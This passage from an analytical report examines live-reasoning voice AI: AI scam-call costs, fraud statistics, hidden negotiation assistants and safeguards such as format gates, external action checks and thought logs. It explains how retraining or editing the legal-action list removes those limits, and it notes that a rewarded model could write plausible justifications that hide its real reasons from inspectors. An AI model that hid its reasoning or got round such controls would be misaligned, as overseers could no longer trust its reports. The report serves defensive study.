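| Human at $2 an hour | None | $0.33 | $0.33 |

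The cheapest AI caller costs about half as much as an American on the minimum wage and nearly twice as much as a worker on $2 an hour. But the worker is also paid between calls, while the software costs almost nothing when it isn't talking. A $2-an-hour worker who spends half of each shift talking costs $0.67 per ten minutes of conversation, slightly more than the cheapest AI.

The table leaves out phone charges, which both kinds of caller pay, and the costs of developing the software and of housing and supervising the workers. A scammer who ran PersonaPlex privately would need a suitable computer but would not pay the five cents a minute.

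Prices have already fallen substantially. In 2024, ViKing's synthetic voice alone cost about 15 cents a minute, three times as much as GPT-Live-1's whole voice layer.

These estimates suggest that reasoning over partial speech raises the cost of a call, contrary to Song and colleagues' warning about cheaper social engineering. With GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning every four seconds adds $0.34, or 55%. Reasoning this often would lower the cost per victim only if it raised the success rate by more than 55%, for example from 2% of calls to more than 3.1%. Reasoning only at units of meaning, as Zou and colleagues' system does, would add less. At two rounds per turn, a call would cost about $0.75, an increase of 20%.

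A scammer cares more about profit than about the cost of each victim. If a scam takes $1,000 from everyone who falls for it, one extra success in about 2,900 calls would cover the additional $0.34 per call. Early reasoning could therefore be worth buying even if it barely improved the success rate, so its effect on victims matters much more than its price.

### What the FBI counts as AI fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 22,364 "AI-related" complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), earlier editions had no such figure, so there is no trend to examine yet.

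A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, such as a cloned voice on the phone, a fake celebrity video or a chatbot that wrote a scammer's messages. The figure leaves out victims who never realised AI was involved and may include some who wrongly suspected it. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it identifies these complaints from people's statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher.

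Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. The category closest to a live phone scam with a cloned voice is the "distress" call, in which a supposed relative needs money urgently. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams, less than 1% of the AI total. AI-related losses were about $19 million for fake technical support and $7 million for government impersonation, two frauds that often involve phone calls. The FBI does not divide its AI figures into calls, messages and videos.

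In August 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times what people reported, so the group seems to have scaled up both numbers in the same way. The higher figure allows for unreported crime but adds little information about AI.

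These numbers all cover 2025, so they don't measure the effects of the newest voice systems, PersonaPlex and GPT-Live, which appeared in 2026. KnowBe4's more recent *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal service, discovered by the security company Group-IB, in which an AI posing as a bank employee conducts the entire call. The service uses the old chain of separate transcription, language and voice services, so its builders evidently did not consider full duplex or early reasoning essential.

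### What does live reasoning itself contribute?

None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning over partial speech, but they give a rough idea of how much the other factors matter.

Automation matters because it removes the limit of one operator per call, and it worked in 2024 with a slow, turn-based system. The caller's story and delivery also matter. Persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other factor in the survey, and an AI won people's trust through text alone.

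Cloned voices probably help most when the caller claims to be a relative. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports that calls in a cloned voice from a trusted number were highly persuasive in an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, but the number may have been as convincing as the voice. In the larger survey, the cloned sister also had a more upsetting story than the caller from MasterCard, so the difference between them can't all be attributed to the cloned voice.

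Better timing would presumably win over some of the people whom ViKing's delays and interruptions put off. However, a full-duplex system can reply quickly and avoid interrupting without starting to reason before the victim finishes speaking. Early reasoning helps only when a good reply takes some thought, as when a victim says, "My son works at your bank, and he told me you never phone about this." A turn-based caller has to answer at once without reasoning or leave a suspicious silence while it reasons, whereas a caller that reasons early could have an answer ready when the victim stops.

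Even then, the answer might not be good enough. When one of ViKing's volunteers asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, ViKing made one up, and the volunteer ended the call. More time to think might have produced a better excuse, but not the real name. A caller that guessed wrong and answered an objection the victim never made would also sound stranger than one that paused.

A fair test would use the same voice, story and language model on live calls to volunteers in a role-play like ViKing's. The only difference would be whether the model started to reason before or after the volunteer stopped speaking. If 52% of people disclosed something to the model that waited, the test would need about 380 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 62%. Smaller effects would take many more volunteers to detect, though a rise of one percentage point could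 still be profitable for a criminal making thousands of calls a day.

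## What does one side gain when the other has no such system?

The side with the system may get a better deal, but nobody seems to have measured this in a live spoken negotiation where only one person had a hidden assistant. The closest experiments used text, offered help to everyone or let AI do all the bargaining. They suggest that good advice has some value, but that people often ignore it or receive it too late.

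The side with the system gains more information about the other speaker, more time to prepare a reply, better memory of what was said, and concealment. Only the extra preparation time depends much on reasoning over partial speech.

### A salary negotiation with one hidden assistant

Suppose a manager and a job candidate discuss pay on a video call. The manager can offer up to $100,000 and the candidate would accept $88,000, but neither knows the other's limit. The manager's computer runs an assistant that transcribes the call and displays short notes beside the candidate's face. The candidate has no assistant and doesn't know the manager is using one.

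The candidate says, "I run payroll for some dental clinics in Tucson, and I was hoping for ninety… well, ninety-five." When she says "Tucson", the assistant looks up similar jobs there and finds that they usually pay about $80,000. The manager heard her say "ninety" himself, but the search also lets him infer that even $90,000 would probably be a large raise for her. He offers $89,000 instead of the $93,000 he had in mind. This guess could be wrong, and she may end the call because she already earns more than he offered.

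The candidate then spends 20 seconds describing a rival offer. A system that reasons over partial speech can use this *preparation time* to compare the offer with the manager's budget and draft a reply. How much time this saves depends on the task. The controller that Song and colleagues trained with their full set of rewards cut the average reasoning left after the endpoint from 10.44 tokens to 8.99. At 80 tokens a second, that saves about 0.02 seconds, too little to notice. The travel requests that Chiang and colleagues tested needed several searches, and starting early saved 196 tokens, or about two and a half seconds, a pause long enough that the candidate might have wondered what the manager was doing.

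At the start of the call, the manager said that the company reviews pay every six months. Half an hour later, he says it does so once a year. The candidate is no longer sure what he said the first time, while the manager can search every word she has spoken. This advantage in *memory* requires only an ordinary transcript and a quick search.

*Concealment* protects the rest of the advantage. If the candidate knew about the assistant, she might think before naming a figure, keep her own notes or ask for the offer in writing.

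Hiding the assistant may also spare the manager a penalty people impose on AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players split 12 points and any two could agree on a split without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all the players were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round (£0.725 compared with £0.879). Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion from deals.

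The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. The experiment did not include people who take advice from AI but speak for themselves, and they might face a smaller penalty. Still, the result gives even a fairly honest negotiator a reason to keep quiet about using an assistant.

### Help in the ear, on a lens or on a screen

*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words through a headset. A small model follows the conversation and decides at silences whether the user needs help. If so, a larger model writes the words, or outputs nothing if it rejects the small model's decision. The system counts silences in half-second units, so it can help when the user hesitates over a name in mid-sentence.

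Fifteen people tested it in live conversation. They spent three to five minutes memorising a text, such as an introduction to quantum mechanics or a biography of an invented person, and then answered questions about it. In another round, they could consult GPT-4o in a web browser while they talked.

| Help | Correct answers | Average time before answering | Disruption, from 1 (low) to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
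| None | 37.0% | 3.29 seconds | Not applicable |
| LlamaPIE | 86.7% | 4.89 seconds | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o in a browser | 88.9% | 13.38 seconds | 4.73 |

The whispered help worked almost as well as looking things up and was 8.5 seconds faster. It still delayed answers by 1.6 seconds, but a listener could easily mistake that pause for thought. The test mainly measured memory, since the questions had correct answers and nobody lost anything when a participant got one right. A negotiator needs advice such as "ask about bonus", and it is harder to judge whether that advice is right.

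Chen and colleagues warn that people could use such a device to cheat in exams, and suggest that a visible headset would help expose them. A visible headset is weak protection because many people wear earbuds for ordinary reasons, and it offers none on a phone call, where the other person can't see it.

Smart glasses can show longer suggestions. *SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes glasses that display advice in the wearer's field of view during a conversation. The system tracks the other person's words, facial expressions, gestures and distance, and builds a profile of their interests and background. To have suggestions ready in time, it stores some in advance and tries to infer what the other person intends. The paper reports 38.3% higher engagement than with comparable systems, and 19 of the 20 people who tried the glasses were willing to use them in real conversations.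 Engagement is a reasonable goal for someone with social anxiety, but it does not show whether the wearer would negotiate a better price.

Yang and colleagues also surveyed 60 people about assistants of this kind. Most (88.3%) would talk to someone who was using one, but only 63.3% would continue if the assistant captured images of them. The questions mentioned the assistant, so the answers don't show that people would accept a hidden one. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that the success of smart glasses in conversation depends partly on whether other people can tell when the glasses are recording.

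An interviewer can also get live help from AI. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) tested a program called ProbeAssist in simulated interviews. The interviews lasted 10.12 minutes on average without AI and 12.65 or 13.76 minutes with it, depending on the version. The interviewers still felt in control but described social drawbacks to using AI in a live interview. In a job interview, longer questioning might give a quiet applicant a fairer chance, or draw out things the applicant would rather not discuss. Applicants can also use AI by reading suggested answers from a window that the interviewer can't see, in which case the interviewer may be judging the software instead of the applicant.

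The same design would work for sales calls. A customer who begins "It's a bit more than we…" has revealed an objection, and an assistant could show the salesperson a suitable discount before the sentence ends. The call-centre software in the Google lawsuit allegedly also gave staff live help.

### Does the assisted side get a better deal?

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a hidden adviser. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips on screen in groups of three, each knowing only their own valuations of the chips. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" made the move without asking for approval. Players could not see whether their opponents were using AI, but all three had access to it, so the study did not test one-sided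 help.

Access to the Advisor brought no measurable gain over groups without AI. Access to the Delegate seemed to raise the group's total gains, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The AI was a better trader than the average person. In simulations, all-AI groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, while human groups achieved 53.7%.

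Much of the Advisor's advice never reached the other players. People asked for it on only 54.9% of their offers, and when they did, they changed the suggestion 29.4% of the time, usually to propose a smaller trade.

Each response took an average of 10.55 seconds out of a 60-second turn. The researchers rejected a slightly better model because it took more than 40 seconds. Reasoning over partial speech could reduce this delay, since the system could do ten seconds of work during a ten-second remark, but it would not make people follow the advice.

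In games where the Delegate was available, players who chose not to use it earned 21.6% more than players in games with no AI at all. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and players who chose to trade without AI may have been better traders to begin with. Still, the result suggests that AI help for one side need not hurt the other. Chips can be worth more to one player than to another, so a good trade benefits both, but in a negotiation over salary alone, each extra dollar for the candidate comes from the manager's budget.

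Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a clearer advantage in haggling. AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, entirely in text. In two of the four rounds, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, about 13% and 12% of the average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker model was.

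The employees did not notice, and rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker one's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. The candidate in the salary call might likewise accept $89,000 and feel well treated. But these agents bargained alone, and a manager who ignores half of an assistant's advice would presumably gain less.

Extra information can even hurt an AI negotiator. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers. Whenever only one side had the relevant information, the other side captured more of the gains. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Agents could work out what the other side cared about, but sellers made concessions without getting enough in return. A manager who learns that the candidate would accept $88,000 can use that fact himself, but he may lose the advantage if he follows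 the model's advice on what to offer.

### Would results from text carry over to speech?

The largest persuasion experiments also used text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. It also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

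The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Speech would remove most of this difference in speed. At three words a second, a debater would take 18 seconds to say 54 words, and a machine would take 98 seconds to say 294. A hidden assistant faces a tighter limit, because its user has to hear or read the advice and then say it. It could still supply a decisive fact that the user didn't know. A false claim might also work, since inaccurate claims in these experiments were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

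In an analysis of 957 debates between students and an AI, students who spoke used more words and repeated themselves more than those who typed (Jain and Wang, 2026, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*). In speech, rapport and tone of voice may also help a human speaker, or reveal that they are reading from a screen.

Coaching people before a conversation avoids having to deliver advice live, but the results are mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. In *ACE* (2024), buyers who received AI feedback after one negotiation paid an average of $12,485 in the next, while buyers without feedback paid $13,091. The coached buyers had already paid $233 less in the first negotiation, so the coaching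 may account for only about $373 of the $606 difference.

### Who can get an assistant?

Many people could run the basic technology. Chen and colleagues built LlamaPIE from two open-weight models and ran it on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, of which the models needed about 11. Even with a strong model reasoning every four seconds, an hour of live analysis costs about $13. A job candidate who used it to negotiate a $1,000 raise could recover that cost many times over.

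Income still matters, because a large employer can pay for the strongest model on every call, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the stronger model wins. The employer also knows what it pays everyone else in the same job, which the candidate's assistant probably can't look up.

Language is another limit. The real conversations that Roy and colleagues used to train PersonaPlex were all in English, and live transcription does not cover every language. A tenant negotiating rent in an unsupported language may get a poor transcript and therefore poor advice.

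An assistant could make conversation more equal for some disabled people. Chen and colleagues hope that LlamaPIE will help autistic people interpret social cues and older people with failing memories recall names. But deaf people can't use whispered prompts, and blind people can't use text on a lens. Someone who stammers might receive prompts at the wrong moments, because LlamaPIE treats all pauses alike. Banning earpieces in job interviews would stop some cheating, but it could also exclude applicants who need them.

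Workplace rules can favour whoever writes them. A company might give its managers an assistant but forbid staff to run their own in the same meeting, to protect confidential information. Consent laws also limit the use of these assistants, though Chen and colleagues cite a count of 38 US states that require only one party's agreement to record a conversation.

### If everyone has one

The simplest response to an unequal advantage is to give everyone the same tools. If the candidate had an assistant too, she could look up the company's pay, keep her own transcript and have a reply ready. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on unequal access to AI agents, points out that cheap, widely available agents could let small firms do work that used to require many employees. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about small charities competing with richer ones. They also warn that equal access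 could shift power to the companies that supply the models, because those companies can decide what their models will argue for.

Even when both sides have an assistant, one may be better than the other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It describes the problem as unlikely to be easy to solve. Credentials would be especially hard to apply to a salary call, since the candidate can't choose a manager with an equally weak assistant.

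Another objection is that equal assistance could make everyone less candid. If both sides expect a machine to analyse every word, neither will think aloud. The candidate might gladly give up $3,000 to work from home two days a week, and the manager might agree, but neither will find out if both assistants advise their users to reveal nothing. People might also stop trusting warmth or hesitation if either could be faked.

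The evidence on how people react to such help comes from personal relationships. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) found that people who discovered a partner's hidden use of AI could come to see the whole exchange as inauthentic. One asked, "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?" Most participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), however, saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One was moved almost to tears when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her.

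Few people expect full candour from someone selling a car, so assistants on both sides would change that conversation less than they would change an apology. Job interviews are in between, because applicants try to present themselves well but the employer needs to hear how they think.

An assistant that serves both sides could preserve some of the benefits of openness. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people negotiate and then talk to an AI system, which tries to learn what each wants and proposes a new agreement that they can accept or reject. In the salary example, such a system could find the trade between money and working from home. Both sides would have to know the system was there and trust it not to reveal their limits.

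### Keeping scammers on the line

Banks and phone companies use the same asymmetry against criminals. The Australian company Apate runs AI agents that pose as potential victims, with different ages, accents and personalities, and the scammers don't know they are talking to a machine. According to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (2026), the idea came from the founder once keeping a scammer on the phone for 44 minutes. The agents try to collect bank account details, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which Apate passes to its customers.

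Apate says its agents have held 2.5 million conversations and wasted 17 years of scammers' time. It also says that it works with Commonwealth Bank and that the telecoms provider TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to Apate's agents. If Apate means 17 full years, the total is about 149,000 hours and the average conversation lasted about three and a half minutes. Scam workers paid $2 an hour would earn roughly $300,000 for that time. The greater benefits probably come from leaving scammers less time to call victims and from helping banks block accounts, but Apate's figures do not measure either.

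An agent that keeps talking may also reveal personal information. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects scams and replies to the scammer. Loosening its safety filters allowed longer, more engaging conversations but made it more likely to expose personal information. An agent with an invented identity has less to leak than one that answers on behalf of a real customer.

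Wasting scammers' time works best when the callers are human. A scammer using AI at five cents a minute would lose about 18 cents on an average Apate conversation and could call other people at the same time. Apate's agents could still collect account numbers from an AI caller.

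## How far do restricted actions and a format gate prevent misuse?

Restricted actions and a format gate keep one research system from answering before a speaker has finished, but it can still analyse the conversation silently, and anyone who retrains the model can leave both out. Limits outside the model can prevent more misuse if the person who wants to misuse the system doesn't control them.

### A choice every half-second

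Song and colleagues built their system on Qwen2.5-Omni, the open-weight model that Chiang and colleagues also used for SHANKS. While someone is speaking, the controller chooses every half-second between waiting and adding a short thought to its notes. Each time, the model receives all the speech so far and all its earlier thoughts. Once the speech ends, it has to write one final thought and then answer.

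In the bank call, the controller might wait through "Hi, I'm down in", write "customer in Miami", and wait again until it can write "card missing". After "on Tuesday", its final thought might be "possible theft, block card". The customer would get a reply only after that final thought.

This action space is much smaller than that of GPT-Live, which can also interrupt and use tools. *DuplexOmni* (2026) describes training examples with labels for when background reasoning starts during the user's turn, when it resets because the user's aim has changed, and when one speaker overlaps with or cuts off the other. Song and colleagues' controller needs no labels for overlap because it never speaks during the user's turn.

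The team trained the controller in two stages. GPT-4o wrote example questions with suitable waits, thoughts and answers, and a speech synthesiser read the questions aloud. The controller first learned to imitate about 74,000 of these examples. It then attempted about 37,000 questions with checkable answers, several times each. A program scored every attempt, and the training made higher-scoring attempts more likely.

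### Six scores and a gate

Each attempt receives six scores, which the program multiplies by fixed weights and adds up.

| Score | What earns a good score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (A) | A correct final answer | 1 |
| Format (F) | Only waits and thoughts during the speech, then one final thought and an answer | 1 |
| Latency (L) | A short final thought | 1 |
| Timing (T) | Thoughts close to the words that change the answer | 3 |
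| Thought quality (Q) | Short, concrete thoughts that support the answer | 1 |
| Consistency (C) | A chain of thoughts that leads to the answer | 0.45, and only if the answer earns credit |

The format gate decides whether the other five scores count at all:

reward = A + F + L + 3T + Q + 0.45 × A × C, if F is above 0

reward = F, if F is 0 or below

If the model answers correctly while the speaker is still talking but gets a format score of −1, its total reward is −1, however good the answer was. If it waits for the endpoint and scores 1 for the answer, 1 for format, 0 for latency, 0.5 for timing, 0.5 for thought quality and 1 for consistency, its total reward is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 4.45.

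Without the gate, an early answer that matched the valid attempt on everything except format would still have earned a reward of 2.45. With the gate, a correct answer given too early earns less than a wrong answer in a valid attempt, which earns 3 if the timing and thought quality are the same.

Timing has the largest weight. A thought counts as well timed if it comes within about a second of a word that matters to the answer. The model loses points if it misses such a word or writes thoughts at nearly every step. The latency penalty is 0.3 for each token of the final thought after the first six, up to a maximum of 3. A separate language model judges thought quality and consistency.

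### What the training achieved

Song and colleagues tested the controller on 8,959 questions in synthetic speech and on 186 recordings of real people.

| Version | Accuracy, synthetic speech | Final thought, synthetic speech | Accuracy, human recordings | Final thought, human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.6% | 10.44 tokens | 64.0% | 6.52 tokens |
| After imitation | 66.1% | 9.82 tokens | 68.8% | 6.64 tokens |
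| After training with all six scores | 70.3% | 8.99 tokens | 65.1% | 6.33 tokens |

On synthetic speech, the fully trained controller came close to the 70.8% the original model scored when it received each question whole. Its final thoughts were 14% shorter than before training.

The human recordings, made by only five people, support a weaker conclusion. The fully trained controller answered 121 of the 186 correctly, two more than the untrained one. The 95% confidence intervals, 58–72% and 57–71%, overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be chance.

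The recorded questions suit a study of pre-emption because the team had GPT-4o write them with a plausible early answer that later words make wrong or incomplete. But the experiment measured only final answers and the length of the last thought, and the paper does not test for misuse.

### How the rules fare against each misuse

Song and colleagues count the penalty for "spurious thinking" as a safeguard, along with the small action space and the format gate. They argue that the penalty keeps the controller in line with "non-interruptive conversational norms".

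The rules do almost nothing to prevent covert monitoring. While someone is speaking, the controller may only wait or write notes, which is all an eavesdropper needs it to do. The controller must also produce an answer at the end, but an operator can keep that answer private or use it as a summary.

No rule restricts what a thought is about. The penalty applies to thoughts that don't help with the task, and the operator chooses the task. If the task is to decide whether a caller is hiding income, the thought "mentions second job" is useful and earns credit, and a controller that missed the second job would lose points.

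The training even guards against too much silence: if every attempt at a question consists only of waiting, the program makes the model try again, because training requires at least one valid thought from before the endpoint. The penalty may still help privacy a little, since a controller that writes nothing about irrelevant remarks stores less about a speaker than one that writes something every half-second.

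The rules are most useful against pre-emption. An unmodified controller can't talk over anyone, and its action space contains no tools, so it can't cancel a booking when it hears the word "Friday". But in the experiments, the endpoint was the end of the recording. A live system has to guess when the speaker has finished, and if it mistakes a pause for the end, it can answer mid-sentence while following every rule.

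Other software can also act on the thoughts. A bank could connect the controller to a program that approves a payment as soon as the note "customer in Miami" appears. The controller would only have produced a thought, but the customer would face the same mistake.

A fraudulent caller who waits for each reply breaks none of the rules. ViKing took turns this way and still obtained information from about half of its volunteers. The latency score might even help such a caller by shortening the pause before a lie. None of the six scores measures whether an answer is honest or whether the person hearing it has agreed to the call. The controller itself would be poorly suited to scams because its training consists of single questions and short answers, so a criminal would have to train it to hold a conversation.

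The restricted actions and format gate don't hinder a negotiator with a hidden assistant either. The manager in the salary call wants short, relevant notes on screen while the candidate is speaking, and training rewards the controller for writing them.

### What happens when someone retrains the model?

The format gate is part of the reward, which affects a model only during training by making some actions more likely and others less likely. If the finished model still answers early, the gate cannot block that answer.

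Song and colleagues do limit the model while the system runs. The program around the model accepts only actions that are legal at that moment, and answering is not legal before the endpoint. But whoever runs the system also runs that program, and can add "answer" to the list of legal actions.

Retraining could also remove the learned habit. Song and colleagues have published their code, and Qwen2.5-Omni's licence lets anyone modify the model, so someone could retrain it with rewards for early answers or without the penalty for needless thoughts. The team's training also left the model's original parameters unchanged and stored what it learned in a small set of extra ones, so anyone who dislikes the restrictions can start again from the original model. The full training used four or five Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent.

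Other projects have already trained models closely related to this controller to behave differently. SHANKS, for example, interrupts people. The Decoder's *New open source voice model listens nonstop* describes Audio-Interaction, which is built on a smaller model from the same family and decides every 0.4 seconds whether to stay silent or respond.

Changing when a model speaks can leave its other abilities intact. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method improved turn-taking and the handling of interruptions without harming the model's reasoning, factual answers or ability to follow instructions. A similar method could presumably reward worse conversational behavior, such as interrupting people.

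Written instructions alone may not be enough to make a model interrupt if it normally waits its turn. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested models from five families and found that explicit instructions to interrupt changed little. Having to retrain the model would stop casual users but not determined ones.

Retraining the model might remove its restraint but would leave its skills of taking notes and choosing a good moment. A limit is more likely to last if it runs somewhere the abuser can't reach, such as a bank's payment system or the servers of a company that hosts the model.

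### Checking each action outside the model

A program outside the model can enforce the rule against early answers. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a request as it arrives and may reason or call tools before the request is complete. If the model tries to give its final answer too soon, the program rejects it, inserts an error message and makes the model continue. The program enforces this rule regardless of how the model was trained or how likely it is to answer early.

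*Voice-Light* (2026) does something similar with speech. The system may start to draft a reply about 160 milliseconds into a pause, but it keeps the text and audio private until it has checked the final transcript. If the speaker was only drawing breath, the system never plays the draft.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, estimates that checking an action takes from microseconds to a few milliseconds with a simple rule, and tens of milliseconds if the rule needs to look something up. People typically leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, so a simple rule would not noticeably slow a conversation. Asking a second language model to approve each action would take much longer, and *SARC* advises against it.

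A bigger drawback is the loss of useful interruptions. A strict rule against speaking before the endpoint would stop a tutor from interrupting to correct an early mistake, or an emergency system from interrupting a routine message when it hears someone else's mayday underneath. Training can also make a model too quiet. Nama and colleagues found that their models missed about half of their chances to contribute.

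An outside program can also be wrong about the facts it checks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such guardrails, notes that they may depend on fallible judgements and that some actions cannot be undone. The rule "Never answer before the endpoint" is only as reliable as the system's guess about the endpoint. A rule such as "Never write a thought about the caller's health" would be much harder to enforce, because a note like "asks for a ground-floor room" may or may not concern health.

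In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured the benefit of outside checks on a text-based airline assistant. The airline's software carried out any correctly written request, even if company policy forbade it. They added four small programs that compared each proposed change with the policy and the customer's booking. With GPT-4o mini as the assistant, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many trials.

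One of the four programs, which blocked cancellations that the policy didn't allow, was right all 161 times it stepped in. Another was right only 5% of the time. A developer who measured only the overall result would have missed this difference. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a request through whenever a checking program crashed. That choice suits a research test, but a bank should block a transfer if the check crashes.

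A comparable test for voice systems could use three versions of a spoken request: one without a break, one with a long pause in the middle, and one in which the speaker changes the request after the pause. The test would run each system on every version, once with the outside check and once without. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, proposes three suitable measures: the share of forbidden actions the check catches, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly refuses, and the delay it adds.

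### Holding back actions that nobody can undo

A system can start work early without serious risk if it separates looking things up from changing them. Hooper and colleagues labelled each tool by hand according to whether it only reads information or can change something. Their system may run read-only tools while the user is still talking. It may also prepare a call that changes something, such as a message to a contact, but it holds the call until the request is complete and the model has stopped revising its plan. Until then, the model can rewrite or delete the call if the user changes the request.

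The new method still saves considerable time under this restriction. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, one of OpenAI's voice models took an average of 7.6 seconds when it waited for the whole request and 4.4 seconds with the new method. Accuracy fell slightly, from 54.9% to 53.2%. Hooper and colleagues did not compare this with a version that ran every tool early, so it is unclear how much time the holding rule adds by itself.

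The best measurement of the rule's benefit comes from a simulation that did not involve speech. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the controller, studies an agent that guesses its next tool call from a user's past calls and later checks the guess. Acting on an unchecked guess carries much the same risk as acting on half a sentence. The team simulated streams of 400 calls, nearly half of them to tools with irreversible effects such as moving money or deleting data. The table gives averages per stream.

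| Rule for acting before the check | Wrong irreversible actions | Early actions that did no irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Take an irreversible action only if confident | 40 | 244 |
| Never take an irreversible action early | 0 | 214 |

The last rule guarantees the zero because it forbids the actions that could go wrong. The simulation is more informative about the delay this causes, as about 41 correct actions in each stream had to wait for the check. It also shows why confidence is a poor substitute for the check. A customer who pays the same supplier every month may want to pay a different one today, and the two requests can look almost identical. In a separate test on real model outputs, some wrong guesses came from past requests with a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1.

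The rule depends on tools being labelled correctly. *SPECMEM* warns against treating a tool as safe just because repeating it changes nothing. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but if it was the wrong file, its owner has still lost it.

Some actions fall between these categories. A restaurant might let customers cancel a table free of charge within ten minutes of booking. *RASSG* (2026) studies such cases, in which a system must decide whether to continue or cancel an action as more speech arrives, based on the cost of cancelling and the time left. Allowing these actions would recover some of the lost speed, but the restaurant would have to reverse a booking after each mistake.

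A direct test for speech would compare the same three rules on recordings of people who correct themselves. It should count wrong irreversible actions and the seconds each rule adds after the speaker stops. The test could include the 177 natural requests that Hooper and colleagues collected, some of which contain hesitations and corrections such as "wait, actually".

Restricting the system to "safe" tools protects customers from an honest company's mistakes, but not from a dishonest company, which can label its own tools "safe". The restriction also doesn't affect monitoring, which only requires reading. Searches made before a speaker finishes can reveal private information, even if they change nothing.

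### Keeping a readable record of thoughts

An outside inspector could learn a lot from the thoughts that Song and colleagues' controller writes, because they are short pieces of ordinary text and each is tied to a known half-second of the call. For example, a log might show that a bank's system wrote "sounds elderly, offer premium plan" four seconds into a call, while the finished transcript would contain only the offer.

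However, the log may not give the model's real reasons. Google DeepMind's alignment team explains in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that even when a task forces a model to write down relevant information, people may not be able to understand it. Models tend to reason in understandable language because they learned from human writing, but some kinds of further training could weaken that tendency. The team has developed a way to analyse when developers can train a model's written reasoning with little risk of making it harder to understand.

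That question matters because Song and colleagues reward the thoughts themselves. The latency score rewards brevity, and the other model's judgements reward thoughts that appear to support the answer. A controller could learn to write a short, plausible justification and leave out a reason that would look bad. The paper does not test whether this happens.

Text logs take up little space and add almost no delay. Their main drawback is the loss of privacy, because they preserve the system's guesses about people, including guesses based on words the speaker took back. A bank that kept all of the system's thoughts for inspectors would also be keeping a new file on each customer. The bank could reduce the harm by deleting logs after a short period and limiting who can read them, but early deletion might destroy evidence a customer needs for a complaint.

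To measure the benefit, researchers could give the controller a secret second task in half the calls, such as estimating whether the caller is ill. One group of inspectors would read only the transcripts and answers, and another would also read the controller's logged thoughts. If the second group found many more of the secret tasks without making more false accusations, the logs would be worth keeping. The researchers should then repeat the test with a model trained to hide the task, since a dishonest operator would want such a model. That operator could also switch the log off, so inspectors would need a way to check that it was complete.

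### A fixed set of voices

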